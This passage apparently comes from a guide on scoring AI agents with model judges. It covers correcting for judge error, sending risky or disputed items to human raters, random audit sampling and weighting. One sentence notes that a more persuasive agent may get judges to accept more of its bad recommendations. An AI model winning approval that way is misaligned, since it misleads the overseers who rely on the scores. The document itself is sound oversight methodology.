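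The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new agent as on the engineers' sample. If the new agent writes more persuasively than the old one, for example, the judge may accept more of its bad recommendations. Barres and colleagues chose not to correct their scores, partly because their error rate came from earlier runs of two models.

### Which items to send back to people

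An evaluator can have two judges from different companies assess every recommendation, with the written rules in front of them, and send an item to people if any of these conditions applies:

- The action would be hard to undo, or either judge considers it dangerous.
- The judges disagree about whether the action is acceptable, or one of them changes its verdict when it assesses the item again.
- The item raises a question on which the judge failed validation, or on which people agreed too little for validation to mean much.

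The evaluator should also send a random sample of the remaining items to people, because none of these conditions will reveal a mistake that both judges make. If both judges are wrong on the same 5% of these items, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake. If people find several mistakes on the same kind of item, they should rate all the items of that kind.

At least three people should rate each item without seeing the model judges' verdicts. When calculating the agent's overall score, the evaluator must weight each randomly chosen item to account for the items nobody checked. If the evaluator sampled one item in ten, each counts ten times.
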